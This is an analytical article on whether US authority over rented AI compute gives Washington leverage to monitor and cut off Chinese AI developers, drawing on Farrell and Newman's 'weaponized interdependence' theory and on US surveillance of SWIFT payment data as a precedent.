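# Remote compute access as monitoring leverage over foreign AI development

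## Renting AI chips across borders

Remote compute access means renting computer chips over a network without taking possession of them. "Compute" is the processing power that trains and runs artificial intelligence (AI) models. American companies design most of the chips that provide it and own most of the world's stock. Some analysts think that if companies in a rival country rent compute from American sources, the US government may be able to learn what they are building and can threaten to cut off their access. In *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, Noah Tan (2026) names insight into Chinese technology companies and future leverage over them as possible reasons why Washington left such rentals unregulated for so long.

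The idea could fail if the company renting out the chips sees little of what its customers do, if customers hide who they are, or if the threat leads the rival country to build its own supply. Most of the evidence is about Chinese companies that use Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centers.

### Chips, training and inference

An AI model is essentially a very long list of numbers, called weights, and using the model means multiplying and adding those numbers billions of times. AI chips do thousands of these operations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few. The chips relevant here come mostly from Nvidia, a Californian company: the A100 from 2020, the later H100, and the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300.

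Chip generations differ so much in power that analysts count chips in H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, following the method of the research group Epoch AI, divides a chip's peak speed on eight-bit numbers by that of one H100. A B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s. The unit is crude because it leaves out memory and software. Nvidia's H20, a chip for the Chinese market, counts as only about 0.15 of an H100, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably the better chip for serving users because it moves data in and out of memory quickly.

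Training builds a model by running enormous amounts of text or other data through chips, which adjust the model's weights step by step until its predictions fit the data. A large model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange results, so they need very fast connections and usually sit close together. Training produces a file of weights that the developer can copy and run somewhere else. Inference means running the finished model for users. A single request needs few chips, but requests keep coming for as long as anyone uses the model.

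Chinese companies have begun to do training and inference in different places. According to TechSpot's summary of Financial Times reporting, Alibaba and ByteDance (TikTok's owner) are training their latest language models partly in Singapore and Malaysia, while Chinese companies increasingly use domestic chips for inference.

### How a rental works

A compute provider buys servers full of AI chips, installs them in a data center, links them together and rents them out. The customer logs in over the internet, uploads code and data, runs the job and downloads the result. Small customers pay by the hour. Large ones reserve a whole cluster for years, and a provider may not order the chips until such a customer has signed. *How Oracle Is Winning the AI Compute Market* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the usual contract with a specialist provider at two to three years, with five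 as the upper end. According to Noah Tan, Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years.

Some providers are very large general cloud companies. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) own over 70 percent of the world's AI compute, though they use much of it themselves. The other providers, called neoclouds, are smaller firms that specialize in renting out AI chips.

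A deal in Indonesia shows how many companies can stand between the chip designer and the renter. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* recounts the Wall Street Journal's investigation of it. Nvidia sold chips to Aivres, a server builder in the United States. Aivres found an end customer in INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that develops AI for finance and health. INF Tech signed a contract with Indosat Ooredoo Hutchison, an Indonesian telecommunications company, which only then bought 32 racks from Aivres for about $100 million. Each rack holds 72 Blackwell chips, for a total of 2,304, or nearly 5,800 H100-equivalents. The chips were in Jakarta by October 2025. INF Tech said that it does no military research and complies with US export controls.

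Nvidia says that it vets its cloud partners before they receive chips, and Indosat's chief executive said that every foreign customer, American or Chinese, goes through the same regulation. Know-your-customer rules would legally require cloud providers to verify who their customers are and who is behind them, much as banks must. In 2023 CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, found that US law did not even require cloud providers to record where their customers were or which chips they could use. The US government has since made such checks a condition of some export licenses. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, the company that receives the chips must screen out unauthorized remote users through "rigorous" know-your-customer procedures, and the license applicant must list remote users from China and seven other jurisdictions.

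### Why renting was not exporting

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, runs American export controls. CSIS's *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI* describes the BIS rules of October 7, 2022, which blocked Nvidia, AMD and other American designers from selling their high-end AI chips to China. Nvidia then made the A800 and H800, which kept most of the speed but had slower connections between chips. BIS restricted those in October 2023, and Nvidia designed the much weaker H20, which it sold in China until April 2025, according to ChinaTalk. The Trump administration later showed it was willing to allow sales of the stronger H200 to China, but Chinese companies could not lawfully import Blackwell chips when they made the rental deals described here.

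Since November 2023, Chinese companies have also needed an American license to buy the chips for their own sites in Malaysia. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that the requirement covers exports to any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the company receives the goods. This gave Chinese companies that wanted to use the best chips abroad a strong reason to let somebody else own them.

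Renting remained legal because the export regulations apply to goods, software and technology that move from one country or owner to another. When a customer in Shanghai runs a job on chips in Jakarta, the chips stay where they are. BIS held that a provider of computing capacity supplies a service, which the regulations do not cover, and that if anyone in the transaction was an exporter, it was the customer. This interpretation had stood for nearly twenty years when the House of Representatives voted to change the law in January 2026, according to Mondaq's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. It dates from a period when cloud computing mostly meant storage and office software, and nobody had reason to think of a rented server as a strategic good.

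CSET found one way to restrict these rentals under existing regulations. The government can forbid "US persons" to support certain activities, a term that includes US citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, American companies, and anyone in the United States. But the prohibition applies only if the person knows what the service supports, and it does not directly bind an American company's separately incorporated foreign subsidiaries. A foreign provider could also avoid the prohibition by keeping US persons off its China sales team.

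Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that since November 19, 2026, BIS has required a license to supply advanced chips for a data center in any country if the supplier knows the data center will provide large amounts of compute to companies that have their headquarters or parent company in China. This requirement covers much of the business described below.

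### Three arrangements

Rentals to Chinese companies differ in where the data center is and who runs it. Both affect the power of the host state, meaning the state with legal authority over the provider, the data center or the chips. Here, the host state is chiefly the United States. A third-country data center is in neither the host state nor the renter's country.

| Arrangement | Who holds the chips | Whose law applies | Who could observe or stop the use |
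|---|---|---|---|
| Data center in the United States | Usually an American provider, such as Oracle | US law, though export controls have little hold because no chip leaves the country | The provider can do both. The US government can collect intelligence through the provider, but export law gives it little power to stop the rental |
| Third-country data center, American operator | The American company or its local subsidiary, often in a building that belongs to someone else | Local law, plus US law over the parent company and over exported chips | The provider can do both. The US government can press the parent company, and the local government can act on the site |
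| Third-country data center, foreign operator with US chips | The foreign company, such as Indosat | Local law, plus US export law over the chips | The operator can do both, and the local government can act on the site. The US government depends on the operator's cooperation or on its control of chip supplies |

The US government can monitor chip rentals more easily inside the United States, but it has more power under export law over rentals abroad. Noah Tan points out that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets US agencies collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad, which makes rentals inside the United States the most exposed to surveillance. BIS has few tools to restrict those rentals. It has more control over foreign data centers because it can attach conditions to chip exports, though for years it chose not to. Tan suspects that Chinese companies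 prefer to rent in third countries because Washington can collect more information at home, but concedes that information about rentals inside the United States is thin.

Gardizy's *China's Nvidia Loophole* reported in 2024 that ByteDance was renting Nvidia's best chips from Oracle for use within the United States, and that the state-owned carrier China Telecom had sought a similar deal with other providers. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues place some of ByteDance's American capacity in Northern Virginia.

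The largest rental probably falls under the second arrangement. ByteDance also rents from Oracle in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues at the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis believed in June 2025 that ByteDance was Oracle's biggest customer for AI chips. They expected the two companies' largest joint cluster to draw 600 to 700 megawatts within a year and perhaps 2,000 by 2028. They gave no chip count, and ChinaTalk treats this cluster as the biggest variable in its estimate of the compute Chinese companies rent abroad.

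It is hard to tell whose compute a data center in Johor holds, partly because different companies rent from the same landlord. Oracle leases space there from DayOne, a Singapore company whose largest customer is ByteDance, according to Bloomberg's *Oracle Said to Advance Indonesia Cloud Services Plan* (2025). ByteDance also contracts with other chip providers in the places where it expands. An outsider can therefore estimate how much compute a campus holds by counting buildings and cooling units, but can't learn whose it is that way. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* uses satellite and drone images to make such an estimate for one DayOne campus in Johor. The estimate grew from 34,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024 to 584,000 in October 2026, about a hundred times the INF Tech cluster. Epoch AI lists the chips' owner as unknown.

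INF Tech's deal is an example of the third arrangement, and ByteDance has planned a far bigger one. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance to access 36,000 Blackwell GPU cluster through Malaysia cloud operator* relays a March 2026 Wall Street Journal report on a cluster of about 36,000 B200 chips in Malaysia, or some 90,000 H100-equivalents, costing around $2.5 billion. Aolani Cloud, which investors set up only in late 2023 under a Cayman Islands holding company, would own and operate the cluster. Aolani had been leasing H100 servers to ByteDance since February 2025, but its existing hardware was worth roughly $100 million, and it was unclear who would pay for an expansion to 25 times that value. Initial payments had reportedly already been made. The Decoder reports that Aolani told the Journal its customers neither own the chips nor have any claim over them, which is what made the deal legal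 under the law at the time.

Local governments matter because they have the most direct authority over the site and the operator. Malaysia has so far supported the American rules. AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that on November 18, 2026, trade minister Johari Abdul Ghani said the country's data center operators should comply with the new US restrictions. Within a week, the government was preparing an advisory for operators, after the US had taken action against entities in Malaysia. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan Ai Leng, 2026) also cites a New York Times report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center of the Malaysian group YTL in Johor.

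Tencent, the Chinese internet company, reportedly rents chips from Datasection, a Japanese company with about 15,000 Blackwell chips, or very roughly 37,500 H100-equivalents. The Financial Times, as quoted by Wccftech, reported that Datasection has contracts worth more than $1.2 billion with one large customer for "a significant portion" of those chips. It identified the customer as Tencent, but that identification rests on unnamed sources. The chips are divided between Osaka and Sydney, according to Stocktwits' *Nvidia Blackwell Chips Reach China's Tencent Via Japanese Cloud Service*, which reports on a Barron's article of December 2025, although accounts of the deal often place them all in Japan. The Sydney order alone was for 10,000 B300 chips, according to Lee and Chen's *Inventec wins Datasection server deal to supply first B300 AI supercluster*.

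Datasection does not deal with Tencent directly. w.media's *Japan's Datasection bets on dominance with GPU supercluster ambitions* traces almost all of its AI revenue in the year to March 2026, about 30.5 billion yen, to a single Tokyo intermediary, NauNau Japan. Datasection says confidentiality obligations prevent it from naming the company behind NauNau, which it describes only as one of the world's largest cloud providers.

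## How control of a hub lets a state watch and exclude

The plan to rent chips to a rival, watch what it does with them and threaten to cut it off applies an older idea about finance and the internet. The political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019) argued that much of the world's money and information passes through a few points, and that a state with legal authority over those points can use them against other states. They called this "weaponized interdependence."

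### Why networks grow hubs

A network consists of nodes, such as banks or computers, and the ties between them. A new node is a little more likely to connect to a node that already has many ties. Each tie a node gains makes it more likely to gain another, so a small early lead can grow into a very large one. The nodes that end up with far more ties than the rest are called hubs.

Farrell and Newman give several reasons why newcomers connect to hubs that others already use. Some services become more useful as more people use them. A bank, for example, gains more from a messaging system that reaches ten thousand other banks than from one that reaches ten. Companies that run networks save money by routing traffic through a central point. Well-connected members also learn of new methods early, which gives others a reason to link to them.

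Once a hub exists, even a better service may fail to displace it, because users will move only if enough others move at the same time. Facebook has kept its users for this reason, despite competitors that intrude less on privacy. Businesses built such hubs for efficiency and profit, with no plan to help a government. But most of the hubs developed in rich industrial countries, above all the United States, whose companies led the relevant technologies when the networks formed.

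### The panopticon and chokepoint effects

The panopticon effect is a state's power to obtain the information that passes through a hub under its authority. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's design for a building where a few people at the center can observe everyone else. The effect is stronger when it is harder for others to communicate without using the hub. Companies add to it by keeping searchable records for their own purposes, which may give a government far more information than its own agents could collect.

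The chokepoint effect is the power of a state with authority over a hub to limit or penalize others' use of it. Exclusion hurts because the hub is much more efficient than any of the alternatives.

Britain had the power both to watch and to exclude before the First World War. So much trade, finance and insurance went through London that British planners could see where strategic goods were going. They also prepared to use Britain's near-monopoly over communications to disrupt enemy economies. Germany tried to escape British control of undersea cables by developing wireless technology.

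To use either effect, a state needs physical or legal control of the hub, as well as laws and agencies that can put the hub to use. If several states share control, they have to act together. The European Union has authority over SWIFT, the cooperative in Belgium that carries payment messages between banks. But the EU has no equivalent of the US Treasury office that enforces sanctions, and Farrell and Newman find that it has controlled SWIFT only when its member governments agreed unanimously, under pressure from Washington.

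A large economy does not make up for missing institutions. Newman wrote in *Panopticons and Chokepoints* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2020) that China and Japan have big markets but in many areas lack the control over global networks that the United States has. Newman attributes much of the difference to "regulatory capacity", a government's ability to set rules for a market, monitor it and punish violations.

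### The internet: easier to watch than to exclude

The internet developed hubs even though its designers gave it many routes so that data could go around a blockage. By 2019, about 300 cables carried 97 percent of the traffic between continents, and a handful of American companies handled a huge share of the world's data. Farrell and Newman already counted cloud providers among the new hubs, because customers were moving both their data and their processing into the providers' data centers.

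After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States used its position for surveillance. Under a program called PRISM, the government could legally compel technology companies to hand over records about foreigners. The National Security Agency (NSA) also copied data in bulk from the networks of telecommunications companies such as AT&T and could search it later. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, called this "a home game for us". The United States did not need its allies' consent and continued the surveillance even when some formally objected.

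Washington used the internet far less to exclude others. Officials had few legal means to make companies cut anyone off, because the United States had committed itself to keeping online business largely free of government control. The Clinton, Bush and Obama administrations also held back for strategic reasons, because they believed that an open internet spread democracy and helped American companies. The government even wrote exceptions into its sanctions on Iran so that technology companies could support openness there.

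The case supports the claim that control of a hub does not automatically let a state both watch and exclude. The government lacked the legal tools and mostly did not want them, so the case can't show how much of its restraint came from weak legal powers and how much from choice.

The restraint was also incomplete. In *The New Network Literature*, a review of a volume of essays on the theory, Stuster (2021) describes Natasha Tusikov's chapter about WikiLeaks, which publishes leaked documents. After pressure from the US government, payment companies stopped handling WikiLeaks' funding, the group lost its web domain, and Amazon disabled its cloud storage. A government with few formal powers over a cloud provider may therefore still get a customer removed.

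### How this differs from other economic pressure

A country with a large economy can demand concessions in return for access to its buyers. This ordinary market power depends on the size of the economy, regardless of the country's position in a network. An embargo restricts only the country's own trade, so the target can still do business with everyone else. A state that controls a hub can interfere in dealings between other parties. *Weaponized Interdependence and Networked Coercion*, Farrell and Newman's closing chapter in the 2021 essay volume, distinguishes traditional sanctions, which denied access to a domestic market, from newer ones, which deny access to the networks underneath the global economy.

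Trade dependence between two countries differs from control of a hub. Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye, who pioneered its study, showed that a state is vulnerable if it relies on another for a good and has no substitute. They also expected global networks to have several hubs and to become less unequal over time. Farrell and Newman expect the imbalance to last, at least in the short to medium term.

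In the introduction to *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, Drezner (2020) adds that a country can escape dependence on one partner more easily than dependence on a network that everyone uses. A state that controls a hub also needs less help from allies to make its sanctions hurt. The target's allies find it harder to help because they would have to build a competing network from scratch.

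The power to exclude depends most on whether the target has a good alternative. Farrell gave some examples in a November 2022 interview with the magazine Japan Spotlight. If Australia refused to sell coal to China, Chinese buyers would pay more and get it elsewhere, so he would not call that weaponized interdependence. A bank that loses access to dollar clearing, the settlement of dollar payments between banks, is no longer a global bank. China's hold on the processing of rare earth minerals falls in between. Other countries could process them, but the work is messy and dangerous, and they would start quickly only if China pressed its advantage too hard.

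### Objections

Drezner complains that commentators now call almost anything "weaponized", which attracts attention and inflates threats. Farrell and Newman share the worry and want to reserve the term for coercion through networks. Their narrow definition makes the theory easier to test, but AI chips don't fall under it just because they are valuable and mostly American.

A state can also cut off a target without winning any concessions. When Drezner wrote, the Trump administration's financial sanctions on Iran and Venezuela had won none, although its threats against foreign companies that dealt with sanctioned countries had worked on European allies. Drezner concludes that control of a hub makes governments more likely to attempt coercion, but that success still depends on much the same things as before. Bruce Jentleson, another contributor to the volume, argues that Farrell and Newman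 measure how much power a state has but pay too little attention to whether it gets what it wants. In Stuster's summary of a chapter by Thomas Oatley, sanctions worked against terrorist organizations and pushed Iran to negotiate, but did less against stronger states such as Russia. This suggests that China would also be hard to pressure.

This objection is weaker against the panopticon effect, because a government can benefit from knowing what a rival is doing even if the rival never makes a concession. Drezner also grants that such knowledge may help the government target its pressure better.

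Other critics think states lose this power by overusing it. The historian Harold James argues that dominant states used to overextend themselves and now overuse their hubs, which drives others to build alternatives. Stuster is not convinced that overuse is the main reason others build them, since a rising power like China would probably want its own networks even if Washington had never used a hub against anyone. Farrell and Newman had themselves predicted that targets would withdraw or build substitutes, and they thought change would come fastest if American allies did so.

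Governments can also misjudge how strong their position is. Before 2022, American, European and Russian policymakers all thought gas pipelines gave Russia lasting power over Europe. Drezner (2026), in *Network and Structural Power*, recounts how European countries then turned to other suppliers, at some cost, while Russia could not redirect its gas without new pipelines. Drezner still finds the United States at the center of most important networks, but thinks Washington may be overestimating how much others depend on those networks.

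Stuster also argues that the theory caricatures earlier scholars as naive about trade and peace. Keohane, for example, described cooperation as a process in which states use discord to adjust to each other. This is a fair correction to the history of the field, but it doesn't affect the argument about hubs.

### Whether rented compute has a hub

The networks that Farrell and Newman studied connect their members to each other, so every bank that joins SWIFT makes the system more useful to the others. A company that rents compute in Johor to train a model, by contrast, gains nothing when other companies train models in the same building. Large providers have advantages of scale, and moving a big job is a nuisance, but a renter can change providers without persuading anyone else to move. The main force that locks users into a hub is therefore weak for rented compute. In this respect it looks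 more like oil, which Farrell and Newman describe as a market with too many sellers to have a single point of control.

The chips are much harder to replace. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, compares the parts of the AI supply chain using the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which squares each company's percentage share of a market and adds up the results. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the score gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce it. US agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

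| Part of the supply chain | Index | Equivalent number of equal companies |
|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud platforms | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory, which feeds data to AI chips | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging, which joins memory and processor | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Machines that print leading-edge chips | 10,000 | 1 |

The index counts companies, and by that measure chip manufacturing has hubs but the cloud does not. Farrell and Newman's argument, however, depends on which state has authority over those companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google compete with each other, but all three are under US law.

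*How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) tries to measure how far American authority reaches through American companies that operate data centers abroad. Its dataset covers 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States, up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated only 18 percent of the projects, but these accounted for 48 percent of total investment, which the researchers used as a rough proxy for computing power. Among projects reported to involve AI, the American share of investment was 56 percent. Chinese companies operated 5 percent of the total by value, though information about projects in China is scarce. The researchers could not identify the operator for 36 percent of the total value, so the American share may be higher.

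The United States thus has a legal claim on all the compute inside its borders and a large part of the compute outside them. Richardson and colleagues caution that control also depends on enforcement, the company's cooperation and agreements between governments. Renters can also go elsewhere, as INF Tech did in Jakarta, where the chips were Washington's only source of leverage.

Chip supply comes much closer to being a hub, though for a different reason than bank messaging. Very few companies can supply the chips, and newcomers need a long time to catch up. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) points out that the power to cut someone off depends on the cost of switching suppliers and the time needed to build new capacity as well as market share. A second chip designer does little to weaken that power if both designers use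 the same factory.

The United States does not control every scarce step in chipmaking. Much of the manufacturing happens in Asia, and ASML, which makes the most advanced chip-printing machines, is Dutch. Washington has extended its authority by changing export rules. Farrell told Japan Spotlight that early controls on Huawei, the Chinese technology company, covered products with more than 25 percent American intellectual property, which hurt American companies while others could still supply Huawei. A broader version, the foreign direct product rule, also covers chips that foreign companies make with American equipment or materials. Farrell calls the process haphazard, because officials disagreed about whether to destroy Huawei or use it as a bargaining chip in trade talks. But the process gave the government the kind of legal tool it lacked for excluding people from the internet.

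### Which effect each kind of control supports

Authority over cloud providers mainly helps a government watch. A provider has at least its customers' accounts and payment records, and a state with power over the provider can demand them. This authority does little to exclude anyone as long as a provider beyond the state's reach rents out similar chips. American law long gave the government more power to watch rentals than to stop them, as it did with the internet. But a renter with something to hide can also choose a foreign provider, so the panopticon effect is weaker here than on the internet, where people often could not avoid American companies.

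Authority over chip supply mainly helps a government exclude. If Nvidia may not sell to a data center, the operator has no equally good supplier. But a chip's seller learns little about the jobs people later run on it. Stopping sales also works slowly, because a data center that can't buy new chips keeps running the ones it has. A bank that loses SWIFT, by contrast, can't send messages through it any more. Only the operator can shut out a customer at once, which is why Richardson and colleagues see operators as a useful complement to export controls.

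A government can combine monitoring and exclusion by attaching conditions to chip sales, as the US rule of January 2026 did with its customer checks, and refusing more chips to operators that don't comply. The November 2026 rule also works through the supply of chips. In finance, a single organization, SWIFT, could both reveal and block transactions, whereas Washington often has to use its control over chips to get cooperation from compute providers it does not control.

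Companies that rent compute also know that their access could be cut off. Drezner suggests that states gained power over earlier networks partly because nobody, including officials in the states at the center, saw the networks' strategic potential while they were growing. Chinese companies, by contrast, are renting American chips after four years of export controls, so they can prepare for a cutoff from the day they sign. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) finds that after a US directive restricted access to frontier AI in June 2026, customers hedged and looked for alternative suppliers, much as Farrell and Newman would have predicted.

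## What SWIFT and dollar clearing let the United States see and block

The United States has monitored and blocked international payments for more than twenty years, so finance offers the longest record of what a state can do with authority over a hub. Banks use SWIFT to send each other payment instructions, but the money itself moves between accounts at banks, which for dollars are mostly in the United States. The US Treasury has monitored payments mainly through SWIFT messages and blocked them mainly through those accounts.

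### One dollar payment, step by step

Suppose a company in Brazil owes $1 million to a supplier in South Korea. Few central banks let foreign banks into their domestic payment systems without a local presence, so the two companies' banks can't simply pay each other in dollars. Each keeps a dollar account at a large bank in the United States, which bankers call its correspondent. Cipriani, Goldberg and La Spada (2023), in *Financial Sanctions, SWIFT, and the Architecture of the International Payment System*, explain how such payments work. In this example, the steps would be:

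1. The Brazilian company asks its bank to pay, and the bank takes the money from the company's account.
2. The Brazilian bank sends an instruction over SWIFT to its American correspondent. The message has fixed fields for such things as the date, the currency, the amount, the sender and the recipient.
3. The correspondent checks the names against US sanctions lists and subtracts $1 million from the Brazilian bank's dollar account.
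4. The correspondent passes the $1 million to the Korean bank's American correspondent through a US payment system such as Fedwire. The first correspondent's balance at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, falls by $1 million and the second one's rises.
5. The second correspondent adds $1 million to the Korean bank's dollar account, and the Korean bank credits the supplier.

If both foreign banks use the same correspondent, step 4 is unnecessary because the correspondent adjusts its own books. Either way, the dollar transfer takes place in the United States, even though neither company is American.

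The second step produces the information. SWIFT records who paid whom, though it holds no money itself. In 2020 more than 11,000 institutions in over 200 countries used it, sending an average of 37.7 million messages a day. About 39 percent of the payment value was in dollars and 37 percent in euros, so SWIFT's records cover a great deal of business that never passes through an American bank.

The United States can block payments mainly at steps 3 and 4. The correspondents are under US law and have to obey the Office of Foreign Assets Control, the part of the Treasury that enforces sanctions. When that office orders them to block a payment, they accept the money and freeze it instead of sending it back, and the owner can't use it until the office decides what happens to it.

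The two roles overlap somewhat. A correspondent also reads the messages it receives, so American banks see a good deal too. And SWIFT can exclude a bank from its network, which removes the normal way to carry out step 2. That bank could still send instructions another way, but slowly and with a greater risk of error. Before SWIFT, banks used telex, a network of connected teleprinters, and one cross-border payment often took more than ten messages. A bank without access to a dollar account has a worse problem, because it can't settle dollar payments however it sends the instructions. Even then, there are a few ways around American banks. Hong Kong, for example, has its own system for settling payments in dollars.

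### How the Treasury got the messages

Governments wanted SWIFT's records well before 2001. Farrell and Newman recount that the Financial Action Task Force, an intergovernmental body that fights money laundering, asked for access in 1992. SWIFT refused, comparing itself to a telephone company and telling investigators to go to the banks. It resisted government pressure for much of the decade.

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the Treasury concluded that it could force SWIFT to hand over data with administrative subpoenas, which a government agency issues on its own authority. SWIFT could not easily resist because it kept a complete copy of its records in Virginia. Until the end of 2009, it stored all relevant messages on two identical servers, one in Europe and one in the United States (European Commission, *Joint Report from the Commission and the U.S. Treasury Department*, 2013),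 so even a payment between two European banks left a record on the American server.

According to Cipriani and colleagues, SWIFT responded to the Treasury's first subpoenas by handing over every message from a given period, and only later did the Treasury limit its demands to particular dates and countries. Analysts at the Central Intelligence Agency then searched the data. Treasury officials said that in 2007 and 2008 the analysts searched less than one percent of the messages the department had received.

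Newspapers revealed the Terrorist Finance Tracking Program in June 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Secretly Tracks Global Bank Data* stressed that the subpoenas were secret and that no judge or grand jury reviewed them. European officials feared that the program broke European privacy law. In June 2007 the Treasury promised to use the data only against terrorism and to limit how long it kept them. It published these commitments that October in *Publication of U.S./EU Exchange of Letters and Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Representations* (U.S. Treasury Department, 2007).

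SWIFT also changed where it kept its records, which mattered more than the promises. On January 1, 2010, it split its network into a European and an American zone. According to Swift's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program*, messages within Europe now stay in its European centers. The United States could no longer obtain them by subpoenaing the Virginia center, so it needed European consent. The European Parliament rejected a draft agreement on February 11, 2010, by 378 votes to 196 with 31 abstentions, according to the legislative tracking site Parltrack. American officials, including Secretary of State Hillary Clinton and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner, pressed for the program to continue. The Parliament approved a revised version in July, and it took effect on August 1.

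The *Agreement on the processing and transfer of financial messaging data* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2010) requires the Treasury to send Europol, the EU's police agency, a copy of each request for data stored in the EU. Europol checks that the request is as narrow as possible. The Treasury may not request data on the Single Euro Payments Area, the system for euro payments within Europe. Analysts may search for a person only if they already have evidence linking that person to terrorism, and they may not mine the data for suspicious patterns. The Treasury must delete unextracted data within five years.

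The agreement exists to give the Treasury access to messages stored in SWIFT's European zone, and SWIFT says its European center must answer legally binding requests. Cipriani and colleagues therefore go too far in writing that US surveillance cannot reach traffic there. Euro payments within Europe are an exception, partly for a technical reason. Banks send them as files over a separate SWIFT service that is designed to keep no archive, so SWIFT has no stored copies to hand over under a subpoena.

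The U.S. Treasury Department's *Terrorist Finance Tracking Program Questions and Answers* mentions two more limits. Analysts may use the data only against terrorism, not against other crimes or the spread of weapons. They also can't see or stop payments as they happen, because the program covers only completed transactions. The most famous example of financial surveillance can therefore be used only to investigate past payments, and officially it can't be used to find out what a rival state is buying.

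These restrictions apply to one program. In 2013, press reports based on documents leaked by former National Security Agency contractor Edward Snowden alleged that the agency also spied on SWIFT's traffic directly. The European Parliament called for suspending the agreement, but it stayed in force.

### What the program has found

Investigators value payment messages because they are accurate. A sender who gives the wrong account number loses the money or has to recover it, so even terrorists have a reason to give the correct details. The 2013 joint report describes how investigators use these messages to find missing suspects. A new bank account in another city suggests that a suspect has moved there. If the suspect keeps the old account, a payment for repairs somewhere else may still reveal their location. Investigators can sometimes trace careful suspects through purchases by people close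 to them.

The report also describes a 2011 plot by Manssor Arbabsiar and a branch of Iran's Revolutionary Guards to kill the Saudi ambassador to the United States. Investigators found a $100,000 transfer from a foreign bank outside Iran to the account of the man Arbabsiar had recruited as the assassin. In another case in the report, investigators traced more than 1.4 million euros from donors in at least 20 countries to a fundraiser for the al-Nusrah Front, an armed group in Syria.

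The Treasury counts its output in "leads", each of which summarizes one transaction relevant to an investigation. It had shared more than 160,930 leads with European authorities by the end of 2022. The European Commission's *Joint Review Report of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022) has the most detailed figures, which cover the three years to November 2021. European authorities requested 508 searches, 202 of which found nothing, and received 47,845 leads. The Treasury sent a further 10,884 leads without being asked. Across all its users, the program ran an average of 828 searches a month, down from 1,115 in the previous review period, according to the Commission's shorter report, *On the joint review of the implementation of the Agreement* (2022).

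These numbers measure the program's activity, not how many attacks it prevented or how often the police would have found the same people anyway. Most of the evidence comes from agencies that run the program or use its results. Europol's position is especially awkward because it both checks the American requests and receives leads. However, an independent US oversight board concluded in 2020 that the program had significant value against terrorism. The published cases support at least a modest version of that claim, which is that once investigators have a name or an account number, the records help them find the person's money and associates.

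Farrell and Newman observe that the dominant parties in EU politics quietly accepted American surveillance of SWIFT as long as the United States shared what it learned. Almost half of all leads in the latest review period went to Europe.

### The law behind the hub

The last section explained hubs mostly through economics, with users joining the network that others already use. Heath (2025), in *Constructing a global panopticon* (Journal of International Economic Law), argues that law also prepared SWIFT for surveillance. Heath identifies four legal processes that create the conditions for a state to weaponize a network: herding, enclosure, legibility and jurisdictional politics. Even the everyday meanings of these terms fit much of SWIFT's history.

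European regulators brought more institutions onto SWIFT's network while trying to protect competition. In the 1990s SWIFT refused to admit La Poste, the French postal service, because it was not a traditional bank. The European Commission ruled in 1997 that SWIFT held a monopoly position and had to open its network to more institutions.

The 239 banks that founded SWIFT in 1973 wanted a network under their collective control, partly because European banks feared that an American bank would impose its own. Their cooperative ended up holding a central archive of other people's payment records.

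Outsiders can read SWIFT's messages because they follow public standards, with a code for each bank and for many accounts. The International Organization for Standardization put SWIFT in charge of maintaining several of these standards. Rules against money laundering added more detail. American banks generally have to collect information on where a payment comes from and who receives it, and a 2006 EU regulation covers the information about the payer that must accompany a transfer. Banks had therefore done most of the work of organizing the data before analysts searched it.

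Jurisdictional politics is the easiest of the four to recognize in the dispute over the Virginia data center, the new European zone and the 2010 agreement. Whoever could claim legal authority over where the records were stored could set the terms for reading them.

A government that wants to monitor a network can require companies to keep records and identify their customers, rather than wait for the market to make the network's activity visible. Know-your-customer rules for compute providers would impose some of these requirements.

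### Iran loses SWIFT, 2012

SWIFT tries to stay out of politics, and it has often succeeded. It turned down demands from human rights groups to disconnect Myanmar's banks in 2004, and in 2014 it resisted similar campaigns against Israeli and Russian banks. It gave way on Iran because both of the governments that mattered to it wanted Iranian banks disconnected.

The campaign to cut Iranian banks off from SWIFT began in January 2012, when United Against Nuclear Iran, a private group of prominent American policymakers, wrote to SWIFT. On February 2 the Senate Banking Committee adopted language that would have let the US government punish SWIFT for serving Iranian banks. On March 15 the EU, which has direct legal authority over SWIFT, banned it from serving the Iranian banks under EU sanctions, including the central bank. SWIFT then disconnected them, as many as 30 banks according to press reports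 at the time. Farrell and Newman think Washington might have struggled to force the cutoff if the EU had opposed it.

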